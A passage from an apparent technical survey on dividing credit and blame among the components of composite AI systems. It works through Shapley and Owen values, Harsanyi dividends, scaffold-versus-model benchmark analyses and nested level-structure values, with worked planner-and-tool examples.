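Weights can also mislead when a router sends each request to a single model. Suppose it sends 90% of requests to model A and 10% to model B. These figures describe the traffic correctly, but each answer comes entirely from one model. If B writes a false answer, B is fully responsible as between the two models. The weights also don't predict each model's share of the errors. If A makes 9 errors in 900 answers and B makes 20 in 100, B has written 10% of the answers and made 69% of the errors. Some of that difference may come from the router sending B harder requests, but these counts don't measure difficulty.

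In stacking, another model learns how to combine the outputs of the others. If this combiner is linear, its coefficients serve as weights and the formula above applies. Suppose instead that it learns to multiply two fraud scores, so that the result is high only if both are. The models output 0.9 and 0.8, and both baselines are 0.5. The combined score rises from 0.25 to 0.72, a gain of 0.47. The first model alone would raise it by 0.20 and the second by 0.15. The remaining 0.12 appears only when both scores rise together, and no weight determines which model should get credit for it.

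### Ensemble games

*The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2021) treats ensemble classification as a cooperative game. Each of the ensemble's m classifiers gives a probability for a label, and the ensemble assigns the label if the average reaches a threshold. For one case whose true label is known, a classifier's weight is the probability it gives to that label, divided by m. A coalition of classifiers is worth 1 if its weights add up to at least the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The divisor stays at m in smaller coalitions, so an absent classifier counts the same as one that gives the true label zero probability.

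For example, suppose three classifiers give the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the average must reach a threshold of 0.5. If missing classifiers count as zero, the first two reach the threshold together, since (0.9 + 0.7)/3 is about 0.53, but no other pair does and no classifier does alone. The Shapley values are then 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If we instead average over only the classifiers present, the first and second each reach the threshold alone, but adding the third to the second lowers the average to 0.45. The Shapley values become 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6.

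With the fixed divisor, adding a classifier can never make a coalition worse, so no classifier gets a negative share. To assign responsibility for mistakes, Rozemberczki and Sarkar therefore define a "dual" game for misclassified cases, in which the classifiers cooperate to get the answer wrong, with weights based on the probability they give to the wrong label. By additivity, they can then sum or average a classifier's shares over many cases.

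In one experiment, they built an ensemble of 1,000 neural networks, each with a single hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons, to classify graphs from Reddit. The larger networks had higher shares of both the correct decisions and the mistakes, presumably because they made more confident predictions. A high share in one of these games therefore indicates influence, but both games must be compared to tell whether that influence is good. In another experiment, they mixed random noise into the predictions of 10 of 20 decision trees. Even slight noise considerably reduced those trees' shares in correct decisions, so the method could help detect bad contributors if labeled cases are available.

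Aggregation can also make an ensemble harder to explain by its input features. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) analyzed five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values. For a single decision tree, an algorithm can compute the features' Shapley values in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. For trees that vote, the problem is #P-hard, which almost certainly rules out any such algorithm. It stays hard even when each tree is tiny, so the difficulty comes from the aggregation.

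Explaining an ensemble with a fixed number of trees takes polynomial time, although the exponent grows with the number of trees. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Limiting the number of models helps less with linear classifiers, because some kinds of explanation are intractable even for a vote between two of them. Ensembles of neural networks are about as hard to explain as one network, since a single larger network can reproduce the whole ensemble.

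These results are compatible with those of Pala and García-Cuesta. An analyst can explain a forest's averaged score by explaining each tree separately and combining the results, but a label chosen by vote does not decompose this way. Where a system offers both, the score is much easier to explain. But explaining the score may not be enough if the question is why an applicant fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

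### Harsanyi dividends

The 0.12 left over in the stacking example is an interaction, an effect that appears only when several components are present together. Harsanyi dividends, which take their name from the game theorist John Harsanyi, measure such effects for every coalition. The dividend of a coalition is what it achieves beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T)

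where the sum runs over every nonempty coalition T that is contained in S but smaller than S. A single component's dividend is its value alone. In the stacking example, the dividends are 0.20 and 0.15 for the two models and 0.12 for the pair.

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

φ(i) = Σ d(S) / |S|

with the sum now running over every coalition that contains i. The two stacked models therefore get 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 and 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21. The planner with two interchangeable search tools has three dividends that are not zero, which are the same three simple games that the earlier derivation used:

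| Coalition | Value | Dividend | Planner A gets | Tool B1 gets | Tool B2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, B2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, B1, B2 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Shapley value | | | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The dividend of −1 reflects the redundancy of the tools, since the two pairs together count the same output twice.

Leave-one-out gives the whole of each dividend to every member of its coalition, so its scores tend to add up to more than the total when components depend on each other and to less when they duplicate each other. In the weighted average with fixed baselines, every coalition of two or more models has a dividend of zero, so the Shapley value and leave-one-out agree. If any of these dividends is not zero, the contributions of some components depend on which others are present, and different attribution rules can give different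 shares.

Different sets of dividends can produce the same Shapley values. Two models that each solve a different half of the tasks get 1/2 each, and so do two models that solve every task together and none alone. Removing one model halves performance in the first case and reduces it to zero in the second, so Shapley values alone are not enough to decide whether a component can safely be switched off.

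### Five parts of a scaffold

The 32 combinations of scaffold parts that Liu tested cover every possible coalition, so we can calculate all their dividends. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.047 on HotpotQA with none of the parts. These are the results for three of them, with the dividends measured from that starting point:

| Parts present | Score | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | +0.237 |
| Reasoning format | 0.099 | +0.052 |
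| Reflection | 0.050 | +0.003 |
| Tools, reasoning format | 0.217 | −0.119 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | −0.075 |
| Reasoning format, reflection | 0.054 | −0.048 |
| All three | 0.271 | +0.174 |

The three parts together did slightly worse than tools alone, although Liu describes the last dividend as a synergy. Adding either the reasoning format or reflection to an agent with tools lowered its score by about 0.07, while adding both lowered it by only 0.013. The dividend is large and positive because the two parts together lowered the score far less than their separate effects would suggest.

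It is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of +0.004 to +0.352, and Liu calls the finding exploratory. The table comes from one run of 100 questions per combination, but Liu repeated some combinations ten times. The averages were 0.233 for tools alone, 0.215 with the reasoning format added, 0.193 with reflection added and 0.220 with both. In an agent with tools, the interaction between the reasoning format and reflection falls from 0.126 in the single run to 0.045 in these averages. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which Liu ran once per combination, the dividend of all three parts is −0.054.

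Liu also fitted a formula that adds a fixed amount for each component, with no interactions. It accounted for 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores. Adding a term for each pair of components raised this to 93.7%, but made the formula worse at predicting the scores of combinations it had not been fitted to. Liu concludes that practitioners can assess the components independently.

That conclusion is too strong. The presence of tools alone accounts for about 86% of the variance, so interactions had little left to explain.

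The tool part also includes the command for submitting an answer, as Liu acknowledges, so agents without it were at a disadvantage unrelated to searching. Among the combinations with tools, the effect of the reasoning format ranges from −0.067, when tools are the only other part, to +0.094, when planning and reflection are also present.

On GSM8K, a grade-school arithmetic benchmark, the choice of combination can matter a lot. The system solved 22% of the problems with tools alone and 24% with all five parts. Adding reflection to tools raised the score to 33%, and adding the reasoning format to those two raised it to 43%, the best of any combination. These figures contradict Liu's claim that an engineer who started with tools and added one part at a time would stop immediately because every addition lowers the score.

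A full factorial design like this one can separate every interaction among the parts it varies, but not the effects of things that always appear together, such as the search tool and the command for submitting an answer. Detecting small effects takes many repeated runs. The results hold only for the model and task tested, and the sign change between the two Llama models suggests that the model itself interacts with the other components.

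### Model or scaffold

The same arithmetic applies when the two components are a model and its entire scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) reports the accuracy of models under different scaffolds, also called harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists some of its results. With SWE-Agent, a coding scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and GPT-5 Medium scored 46%. With HAL's generalist scaffold, they scored 34% and 12%.

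From a baseline of GPT-5 in the generalist scaffold, changing the model adds 22 points, changing the scaffold adds 34, and changing both adds 56. The dividend of the pair is zero, so every rule discussed so far assigns 22 points to the model and 34 to the scaffold. Other models do not fit this pattern. The difference between the scaffolds was nearly 48 points for o4-mini, compared with 34 for GPT-5.

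Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. Researchers often convert success rates to logits, the logarithm of the odds of success, so that a rise from 94% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. On that scale, SWE-Agent improves GPT-5 by 1.83 and Claude by 1.42, so the dividend is no longer zero.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, used logits to analyze HAL's results for 18 models. The benchmark and the cost of the run explained about half of the variance in scores. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The scaffold's effect varied between models, and on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed.

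These results do not establish that scaffolds matter more than models in general. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, usually alongside the generalist scaffold, so the analysis mainly compares specialist scaffolds with one generalist. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a weaker baseline would have made the specialists look even better. They also held cost constant, so if stronger models cost more to run, the calculation attributes part of their advantage to price.

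Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed almost 30,000 runs from the same leaderboard without adjusting for cost. They could not tell whether models or scaffolds caused more variation in overall performance (the probability was about 50% for each). Scaffolds seemed to have more influence on which tasks a system solved (a probability of 84%). Two scaffolds can therefore have similar scores but fail on different tasks, which an average over the benchmark does not show.

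Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliable the rankings are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking combinations of a model and a scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and adding tasks does not test how a model would do in an untried scaffold.

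A balanced experiment avoids the problem of missing combinations. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. For a model m, a scaffold h and a run r, they split the average score into

y(m, h, r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, r)

Here μ is the overall average, α and β are the separate effects of the model and the scaffold, γ is their interaction, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. Because every model ran in every scaffold, the variances of these parts add up exactly to the total. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%.

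The repeated runs are needed to separate the interaction from luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models in four scaffolds, with each combination run once on 15 tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, a difference of only four tasks.

Even in a balanced experiment, a component's share of the variance measures how much the tested options differ from one another, not how responsible the component is for the outcome. If all five models had been identical, the model's share would have been zero, even though no scaffold can do anything without a model. Wang and colleagues' results also depended on which models they included. On questions about long patient histories, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold across all five models, but less across only three of them.

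Comparing whole scaffolds also does not show which of their mechanisms matter, so Wang and colleagues built their own scaffold and disabled one mechanism at a time. With all mechanisms on, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.18 on web browser tasks. The score fell by 0.17 without summaries of earlier steps, by 0.18 without a plan, and by 0.15 when the model had to search for its tools instead of seeing them listed. These losses add up to 0.50, far more than the full score of 0.18. The scores varied a lot between runs, but such a large excess suggests that the mechanisms depended on one another. Identifying which ones did would require testing all eight combinations of the three.

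The scaffold may matter less to the accuracy of stronger models, at least in coding. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a much more elaborate one. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models. However, scores close to a benchmark's maximum leave little room for any component to make a difference, and the best systems now solve more than 99% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

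Developers can also create interactions deliberately. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt Claude Code to Claude, so that each works better with the other than with anything else. They note that Claude models did exceptionally well in that scaffold, although they cannot tell from their data whether joint training was the reason. The Shapley value would split such a gain, a dividend of the pair, equally between the model and the scaffold, but a customer who replaced either one would lose all of it.

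## Owen values: dividing between groups, then within them

Claude and Claude Code come from the same company, so a customer who leaves that company loses both. Components often come in such groups, for example one vendor's models, a team of agents under one orchestrator, or several search tools that query the same index. The Shapley value does not account for these groups. It averages over every order in which components could join, including orders in which a component joins when only half of a vendor's products are present.

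In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a value for players who come in groups. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2010), in *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure*, define it using only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. A component's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over these orders.

### Joining group by group

Take the planner A and the two interchangeable search tools B1 and B2 again, where the output occurs if the planner and at least one tool are present. Suppose the tools form one group and the planner is a group by itself. Two of the six orders no longer count, because in them the planner joins between the two tools. Four remain:

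| Order of joining | A adds | B1 adds | B2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B2, B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1, B2, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2, B1, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Owen value) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The planner completed the output in both of the excluded orders, so its share falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

For the general formula, write m for the number of groups and b for the number of components in i's own group. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give it as

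Ow(i) = Σ Σ [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! (b − |S| − 1)! / b! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

The first sum runs over every set R of other groups, and Q contains all the members of those groups. The second runs over every subset S of i's own group that excludes i. The two fractions are Shapley's weights, applied once to the groups and once to the members of i's group. Coalitions that split two or more groups never appear. With twelve agents in four teams of three, this leaves 208 of the 4,096 coalitions to measure.

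The formula amounts to playing two games in sequence. In the first, called the quotient game, the players are whole groups, and a set of groups is worth whatever all their members achieve together. A group's Shapley value in this game equals the sum of its members' Owen values. Here the planner and the group of tools can succeed only together, so each side gets 1/2.

The second game divides a group's total among its members. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) describes a member's Owen value as its Shapley share of its group's Shapley value. In the second game, each subset of the group is worth what it would get if it replaced the whole group in the quotient game. Either tool alone would get 1/2 against the planner, and so would both together. A tool therefore adds 1/2 if it joins its group first and nothing if it joins second, which averages to 1/4.

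*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses this structure for a model that forecasts a load partly from its values on the previous seven days. Those seven inputs count as one player rather than seven alongside the model's other features, and the Owen value then splits their joint share among the days.

### The five axioms

Owen proved that his value is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Three of them, efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, carry over from the Shapley value, except that additivity now applies only to games with the same groups. The other two replace ordinary symmetry:

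- Symmetry within groups: two components in the same group with identical marginal contributions get equal shares.
- Symmetry between groups: two groups with identical marginal contributions in the quotient game get equal totals.

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) note in *Dimensions of Power* that the Owen value violates ordinary symmetry, because two identical components in different groups can get different shares.

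Harsanyi dividends show how the axioms lead to the formula. Additivity lets us divide each dividend separately. The groups with members in the dividend's coalition are symmetric, so they get equal parts, and the members involved from any one group are symmetric too. Everyone else is a null player. This gives

Ow(i) = Σ d(T) / [ g(T) × c(i, T) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition T that contains i, g(T) is the number of groups with a member in T, and c(i, T) is the number of members of T from i's own group. In the planner game, tool B1 gets 1/2 from the dividend of 1 that it shares with A and −1/4 from the dividend of −1 for all three components, which again makes 1/4.

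In *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005) argue that additivity, one of the five axioms, is mathematically elegant but expresses no idea of fairness. They replace it and the null-player axiom with marginality, which requires a component's share to depend only on its own marginal contributions and the grouping. The Owen value is the only value that satisfies marginality, efficiency and the two symmetry axioms, so the same shares can be justified without assuming additivity.

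Symmetry between groups is the more contentious assumption, because it ignores group size. Suppose a planner and ten agents must all do their part for a task to succeed. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/11 of the credit. If the ten agents form a group, the Owen value gives the planner 1/2 and each agent 1/20, although all eleven are equally necessary.

He and colleagues show that a weaker version of this axiom is enough if another axiom is added. The weaker version requires equal totals only when no member of either group adds anything unless every member of the other group is present. The added axiom keeps a group's shares the same across certain games with equal totals. The planner and the ten agents meet even the stricter condition, so the weaker axiom still requires a split of 1/2 and 1/2. Anyone who objects to that split has to reject the Owen value itself.

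### Copies, steps and rivals

The Owen value is useful mainly because it makes a group's total credit depend less on how finely a developer has divided the group into components. Suppose the planner has k identical search tools instead of two. Under the Shapley value, the planner completes the output unless it joins first, so it gets k/(k+1) of the credit and the tools together get 1/(k+1). The tools' total falls from a half with one tool to a tenth with nine, although the system searches equally well in both cases. If the tools form a group, the Owen value keeps their total at 1/2 for any k.

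Dividing a component can also increase its total. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that under the Shapley value, a player never loses by splitting into two copies in a submodular game. In such a game, a player adds less when more others are present. For example, suppose there are two rival search tools, either is enough on its own, and no planner is involved. Each tool gets 1/2. If the owner of one registers a copy, each of the three tools gets 1/3, so that owner's total rises to 2/3.

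The planner game is not submodular, because a tool adds more when the planner is there. Copies of a component therefore lose credit to components they work with and gain it from components they could replace. A developer who divides one component into several steps that are all necessary also gains:

| What happens to one of two components | Shapley: pieces together | Owen: pieces in one group |
|---|---|---|
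| k copies, any one of which is enough for a planner | 1/(k+1) | 1/2 |
| k copies, competing with one rival | k/(k+1) | 1/2 |
| k steps, all needed together with a planner | k/(k+1) | 1/2 |

When an output causes harm, these shares are blame, and the incentives reverse. A vendor whose product is one of two necessary components gets half the blame under the Shapley value. If an auditor lists the product as nine necessary steps, the vendor gets nine tenths. Grouping the steps prevents this, but only if the auditor knows they belong together.

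### Whoever draws the groups moves the blame

Now put the planner and B1 in one group and leave B2 by itself. The first group can produce the output without B2, so it gets the full 1 in the quotient game and B2 gets nothing. These are the shares under every possible grouping of the three components:

| Groups | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate, or all in one group | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
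| {A} and {B1, B2} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {A, B1} and {B2} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| {A, B2} and {B1} | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The two tools are identical, yet one can get 1/4 and the other 0. The supplier of B2 would like the auditor to treat A and B1 as one product if the output is a leaked password, but to group B2 with B1 if it is a valuable answer.

A reasonable grouping can still produce odd shares inside a group. Without B2, the planner and B1 would get 1/2 each. Adding B2 as a separate group leaves their total at 1 and gives B2 nothing, but it moves 1/4 from B1 to the planner. This happens because, in the second game, the planner alone would get 1/2 by working with B2, whereas B1 alone would get nothing because it has no other partner. Calvo and Gutiérrez construct a similar case with owners of gloves and conclude that the Owen value lacks solidarity, meaning that a change outside a group can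 make one member better off at another's expense.

That result may be sensible among people. Calvo and Gutiérrez quote the usual motive for forming a group, to bargain better with outsiders, as in "I will have to check this with my wife/husband". A planner cannot threaten to leave B1 for B2, so for components the extra 1/4 has to rest on the technical fact that the planner could produce the output with either tool.

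The owners of components can bargain and can also choose how to present what they own. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, study payments to people who supply training data in batches. If each supplier is one player, a supplier can raise its total payment by splitting its data among subsidiaries. They call this a "shell company attack" and prove that splitting raises the supplier's total on average under a condition typical of learning curves, where each addition of the same type of data helps less than the last and this decline in benefit gradually levels off.

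The same attack works on the Owen value, because its group totals come from the quotient game. Suppose two vendors each supply two search tools and any one of the four is enough. Each vendor gets 1/2. If one vendor splits its tools between two separate companies, each of the three resulting groups gets 1/3, and that vendor's total rises to 2/3 without any change to the system.

To fix this, Lee and colleagues add an axiom called faithfulness, which requires that a group's total not depend on how the other components are grouped. The Owen value violates it, since in the planner game B2 alone gets 1/6 if A and B1 are separate and 0 if they form a group. The only rule that satisfies faithfulness together with suitable versions of efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the null-player axiom is to give each group the sum of its members' ordinary Shapley values. In the example with two vendors, each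 tool then gets 1/4 and each vendor 1/2, no matter how many companies own the tools.

But adding up Shapley values brings back the dilution, since nine copies of a search tool would again share a tenth of the credit. No rule can avoid both problems, because a group's total has to depend on the list of components if it doesn't depend on the grouping. Lee and colleagues can accept this because a single data point is a natural smallest unit. A composite system has no such unit, since a developer can present the same search function as one tool or as five. The Owen value seems preferable where the list of components is arbitrary but ownership is clear, while the sum of Shapley values seems preferable where the list is fixed and owners can easily reorganize.

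### Other rules for grouped components

Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze had already studied games with groups in 1974. Their rule treats each group as a separate game and gives its members their Shapley values in that game. With the groups {A, B1} and {B2}, A and B1 get 1/2 each and B2 gets 0. With {A} and {B1, B2}, all three get 0, because neither group can produce the output alone. The rule suits groups that operate separately, such as two independent deployments, but it cannot divide an output that several groups produce together.

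The Banzhaf–Owen value keeps Owen's two levels but at each level averages equally over all coalitions instead of over orders of joining. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) give its formula in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. The two fractions in Owen's formula become 1/2^(m−1) and 1/2^(b−1). With two groups of one or two components each, these weights equal Owen's. With three interchangeable tools, the planner still gets 1/2 but each tool gets 1/8, so the tools together get 3/8 and 1/8 of the output remains unassigned. With ten tools, their total is about 1/100. The rule therefore loses both efficiency and the protection against dilution. Calvo and Gutiérrez mention a hybrid that applies Banzhaf's weights between groups and Shapley's within them, which would keep the tools' total at 1/2.

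The two-step Shapley value, which Yoshio Kamijo introduced in 2009, gives every group the same total as the Owen value but divides it differently. Each member first gets its Shapley value in the game that its group could play alone. The members then split equally whatever the group gains or loses by playing with the others:

Ψ(i) = φ(i in its own group) + [ total of the group − v(group) ] / b

With {A, B1} and {B2}, the planner and B1 now get 1/2 each, and adding B2 no longer shifts credit between them. However, the two-step value can give credit to useless components. Suppose the planner works with a group made up of a search tool and a logging tool that never affects the output. The Owen value gives the search tool 1/2 and the logging tool 0. The two-step value gives them 1/4 each, because neither achieves anything without the planner and they split the group's gain equally. This makes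 it a poor way to find out which tool matters, though it may be a fair way to pay a team of people.

These rules differ in a small detail of the symmetry axiom. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, state that two members of a group must get equal shares if they contribute equally to coalitions inside that group. They present the Owen value as the only rule that satisfies this and three other axioms. But the planner and B1 contribute equally inside their group, since neither does anything without the other, so this axiom would give them equal shares, while their Owen values are 3/4 and 1/4. Owen's own axiom requires equal shares only when two members contribute equally to all coalitions, including those with outsiders. Kamijo's value satisfies Zhou and colleagues' version.

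### Grounds for a partition

Since the grouping changes the shares, it needs a justification that does not depend on who would benefit. Ownership is the most obvious basis, and it is usually easy to document. It suits a company that wants to know what it would lose by ending a vendor's contract, because that would remove all of the vendor's components at once, which is the change the quotient game measures. However, companies can change the grouping by reorganizing, as in the shell company attack.

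Agents could also be grouped by shared weights. Agents that run on the same model may fail on the same inputs, and they all change when the developer updates the model. But grouping them this way can produce groups too large to be useful. Lu and colleagues include the Owen value among the rules they compare, with agents partitioned into modules. In their main experiments, every agent runs on GPT-5.4, so grouping by model would put the whole team in one group, and the Owen value would equal the Shapley value.

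A third approach groups components whose outputs are statistically dependent. Miroshnikov and colleagues do this for the input features of a model. They measure dependence with the maximal information coefficient, which is zero only for independent variables and also detects nonlinear relationships. In one test, they generated seven variables in three groups: a number and three noisy functions of it (its square, its sine and its half), the two coordinates of points near a circle, and one unrelated variable. Their method recovered all three groups. Clustering by ordinary correlation with the same cutoff joined only the number and its half.

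In a composite system, this would mean grouping models that tend to make the same mistakes. The groups then come from data rather than a contract, but they can change with the set of tasks, since two models may agree on arithmetic but differ on law.

The workflow may also suggest groups, such as all the components that retrieve documents or all those that check an answer. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the performance of such systems depends on the structure of the workflow as well as on which agents are present, so the value being divided should be defined on that structure. A partition captures only a little of that structure, because it records which components belong together but not how work passes between them.

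These criteria can conflict. One vendor may supply both a planner (A) and a search tool (B1), while a second vendor supplies an identical search tool (B2). Grouping by ownership gives {A, B1} and {B2}, and the second vendor's share is 0. Grouping by workflow gives {A} and {B1, B2}, and its share is 1/4. Both shares are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures what the second vendor added to a product that already worked, and the second measures how much of the output depended on search, split between two equal tools. An auditor who cannot choose between these measures could report both. Choosing the partition before the outcome is known would at least make it harder to pick one that protects a particular party.

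Zhou and colleagues write that the Owen value's effectiveness "critically depends on how feature groups are defined". They explain the decisions of image classifiers, with pixels as the players. The standard SHAP software divides an image into rectangles, which can group half of a phone with the background. Zhou and colleagues instead form groups along the edges of objects, and report more precise explanations than other SHAP variants on several image datasets. Boundaries in composite systems are rarely as easy to check as the edges of objects in an image.

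### Stability of group shares

The totals of well-chosen groups can be more reliable than the shares of individual members, even if the choice of groups is debatable. Miroshnikov and colleagues worked at Discover Financial Services, and US lenders have to explain rejections to applicants. The researchers point out that many models can fit the same data about equally well yet produce very different explanations.

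For example, suppose two inputs are almost copies, and both have an average of 0 and a value of 1 for this applicant. One model adds the two inputs, and another doubles the first and ignores the second. Their predictions are nearly identical for every real applicant. But if SHAP replaces absent inputs with values drawn independently from the data, the shares are 1 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 0 for the second. A lender that retrains its model could therefore give a different reason for the same decision. The total for the pair is 2 in both cases.

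Another way to fill in absent inputs is to draw values that are plausible given the inputs still present. Both models then get shares of about 1 and 1. This method becomes infeasible with many inputs. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are statistically independent, the two methods of filling in give the same group totals. A small change in the model's predictions can then cause only a small change in those totals. The Owen values of a group's members add up to this stable total, although the individual shares may still be unstable if the members depend on each other. Sums of ordinary Shapley values have the same guarantee only if the groups' effects add up without interactions.

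The independence condition is hard to meet. Models from different vendors may have learned from much of the same public text, so their errors could be correlated even if the vendors are unconnected. An engineer who removes components and reruns the system avoids part of the problem, because there are no missing values to fill in, but duplicates can still make individual shares unstable. Suppose the planner always uses B1, and a developer adds a rule to switch to B2 if B1 is unavailable. As long as B1 works, the system's outputs do not change. With the tools in one group, their Owen values change from 1/2 and 0 to 1/4 and 1/4, but their total stays at 1/2. Under the Shapley value, their total falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

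This stability holds only while the partition stays the same. A new partition creates a new quotient game, and Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different partitions. If a company reports each vendor's share every quarter and moves a tool to another group, it has to recalculate the earlier quarters with the new partition to tell whether a vendor's contribution has changed.

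## Nested games: groups inside groups

The Owen value allows for only one layer of groups, but many composite systems have several. A system may contain teams, each team several agents, and each agent its own tools and inputs. *Implementation of the Levels Structure Value* (Vidal-Puga, 2002) gives the example of the European Parliament, where members belong to parties and parties with similar views belong to larger alliances. Zhou and colleagues group an image's pixels in a similar way, dividing the image into a car and its background, the car into parts, and the parts into pixels.

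Game theorists describe such a hierarchy with a level structure, a sequence of increasingly coarse partitions. At the lowest level, each component is its own group. Each higher level merges some groups from the level below without splitting any, and the top level is a single group containing every component.

*A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (Winter, 1989) develops a value for nested groups, following a suggestion Owen made in 1977. The calculation considers every order in which the components could join, except those in which an outsider joins between two members of the same group, at any level. A component's share is its average marginal contribution over the remaining orders. This is the Owen value when there is one layer of groups and the Shapley value when there are none.

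### Opening up a search tool

When the two interchangeable search tools B1 and B2 are in one group, the planner A gets 1/2 and each tool gets 1/4. Now suppose an auditor discovers that B1 consists of r, which turns the question into a search query, and s, which runs the query. Neither part is useful without the other. The output occurs (v = 1) if A is present together with either B2 or both r and s.

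| Groups | Orders that count | A | B2 | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| {A} and {r, s, B2} | 12 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| {A} and {{r, s}, B2} | 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Grouping the search components excludes the 12 orders in which the planner joins after some of them and before others. The planner completed the output in 8 of those 12. In the remaining orders, it joins either first, adding nothing, or last, adding everything, so its share falls to 1/2. B2 gets all the credit the planner loses.

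B2 now gets 1/3, while r and s together get only 1/6, although the pair does the same job as B2, because B2 can still join between r and s. If the planner and r have already joined, B2 completes the output before s arrives. Putting r and s in an inner group excludes the four orders in which B2 comes between them. B2 completed the output in the two where the planner came first, and the planner completed it in the two where it came last. In the remaining eight orders, the planner completes the output in four, B2 in two, and r and s in one each.

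B2 again gets 1/4, as it did when B1 counted as a single tool, and r and s split B1's old share. So an auditor can describe B1 in as much detail as necessary without changing any other component's share, as long as B1's parts stay together in a group.

### Adding up at every level

*Values for level structures with polynomial-time algorithms, relevant coalition functions* (Besner, 2020) extends the dividend formula for the Owen value to any number of levels. At each level, starting from the top, the formula splits a dividend equally among the subgroups that have a member in its coalition. In the example, the coalition of all four components has a dividend of −1. The planner and the search group each get −1/2. The search group's share splits into −1/4 for B2 and −1/4 for the pair, and the pair's share splits into −1/8 each for r and s. The coalition of A, r and s has a dividend of 1. Half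 goes to the planner and half to the pair, because B2 is not in the coalition, so r and s get 1/4 each. In total, r gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

As with the Owen value, a group's share in the quotient game equals the sum of its members' shares, but here this holds at every level. Someone who only needs team totals can therefore calculate them without looking inside the teams, and a later breakdown by agent or tool will add up to the same totals.

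Calvo, Lasaga and Winter proved in 1996 that Winter's value is the only rule that divides the full total and also has a property called balanced contributions. This property applies to any two groups with the same parent, meaning that they sit directly inside the same larger group. Removing either group must change the other's share by the same amount and in the same direction. In the example, removing B2 raises the pair's total from 1/4 to 1/2, and removing the pair raises B2's share by the same amount.

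In many hierarchies the parts also depend on a leader. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (Chi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the value of the data used to train a graph neural network, where some data points affect training only through others. It therefore also requires each point to join before the points that depend on it, because those would otherwise contribute nothing.

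Applying the same restriction to a planner and its workers removes all the planner's credit if it can do nothing without tools, even though the output never occurs without it. If A has to join before the search tools, it adds nothing in any of the four remaining orders, so A gets 0, B2 gets 1/2, and r and s get 1/4 each. Chi and colleagues' application differs because the points at the top carry labels, so they help training by themselves.

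### A chain of separate games

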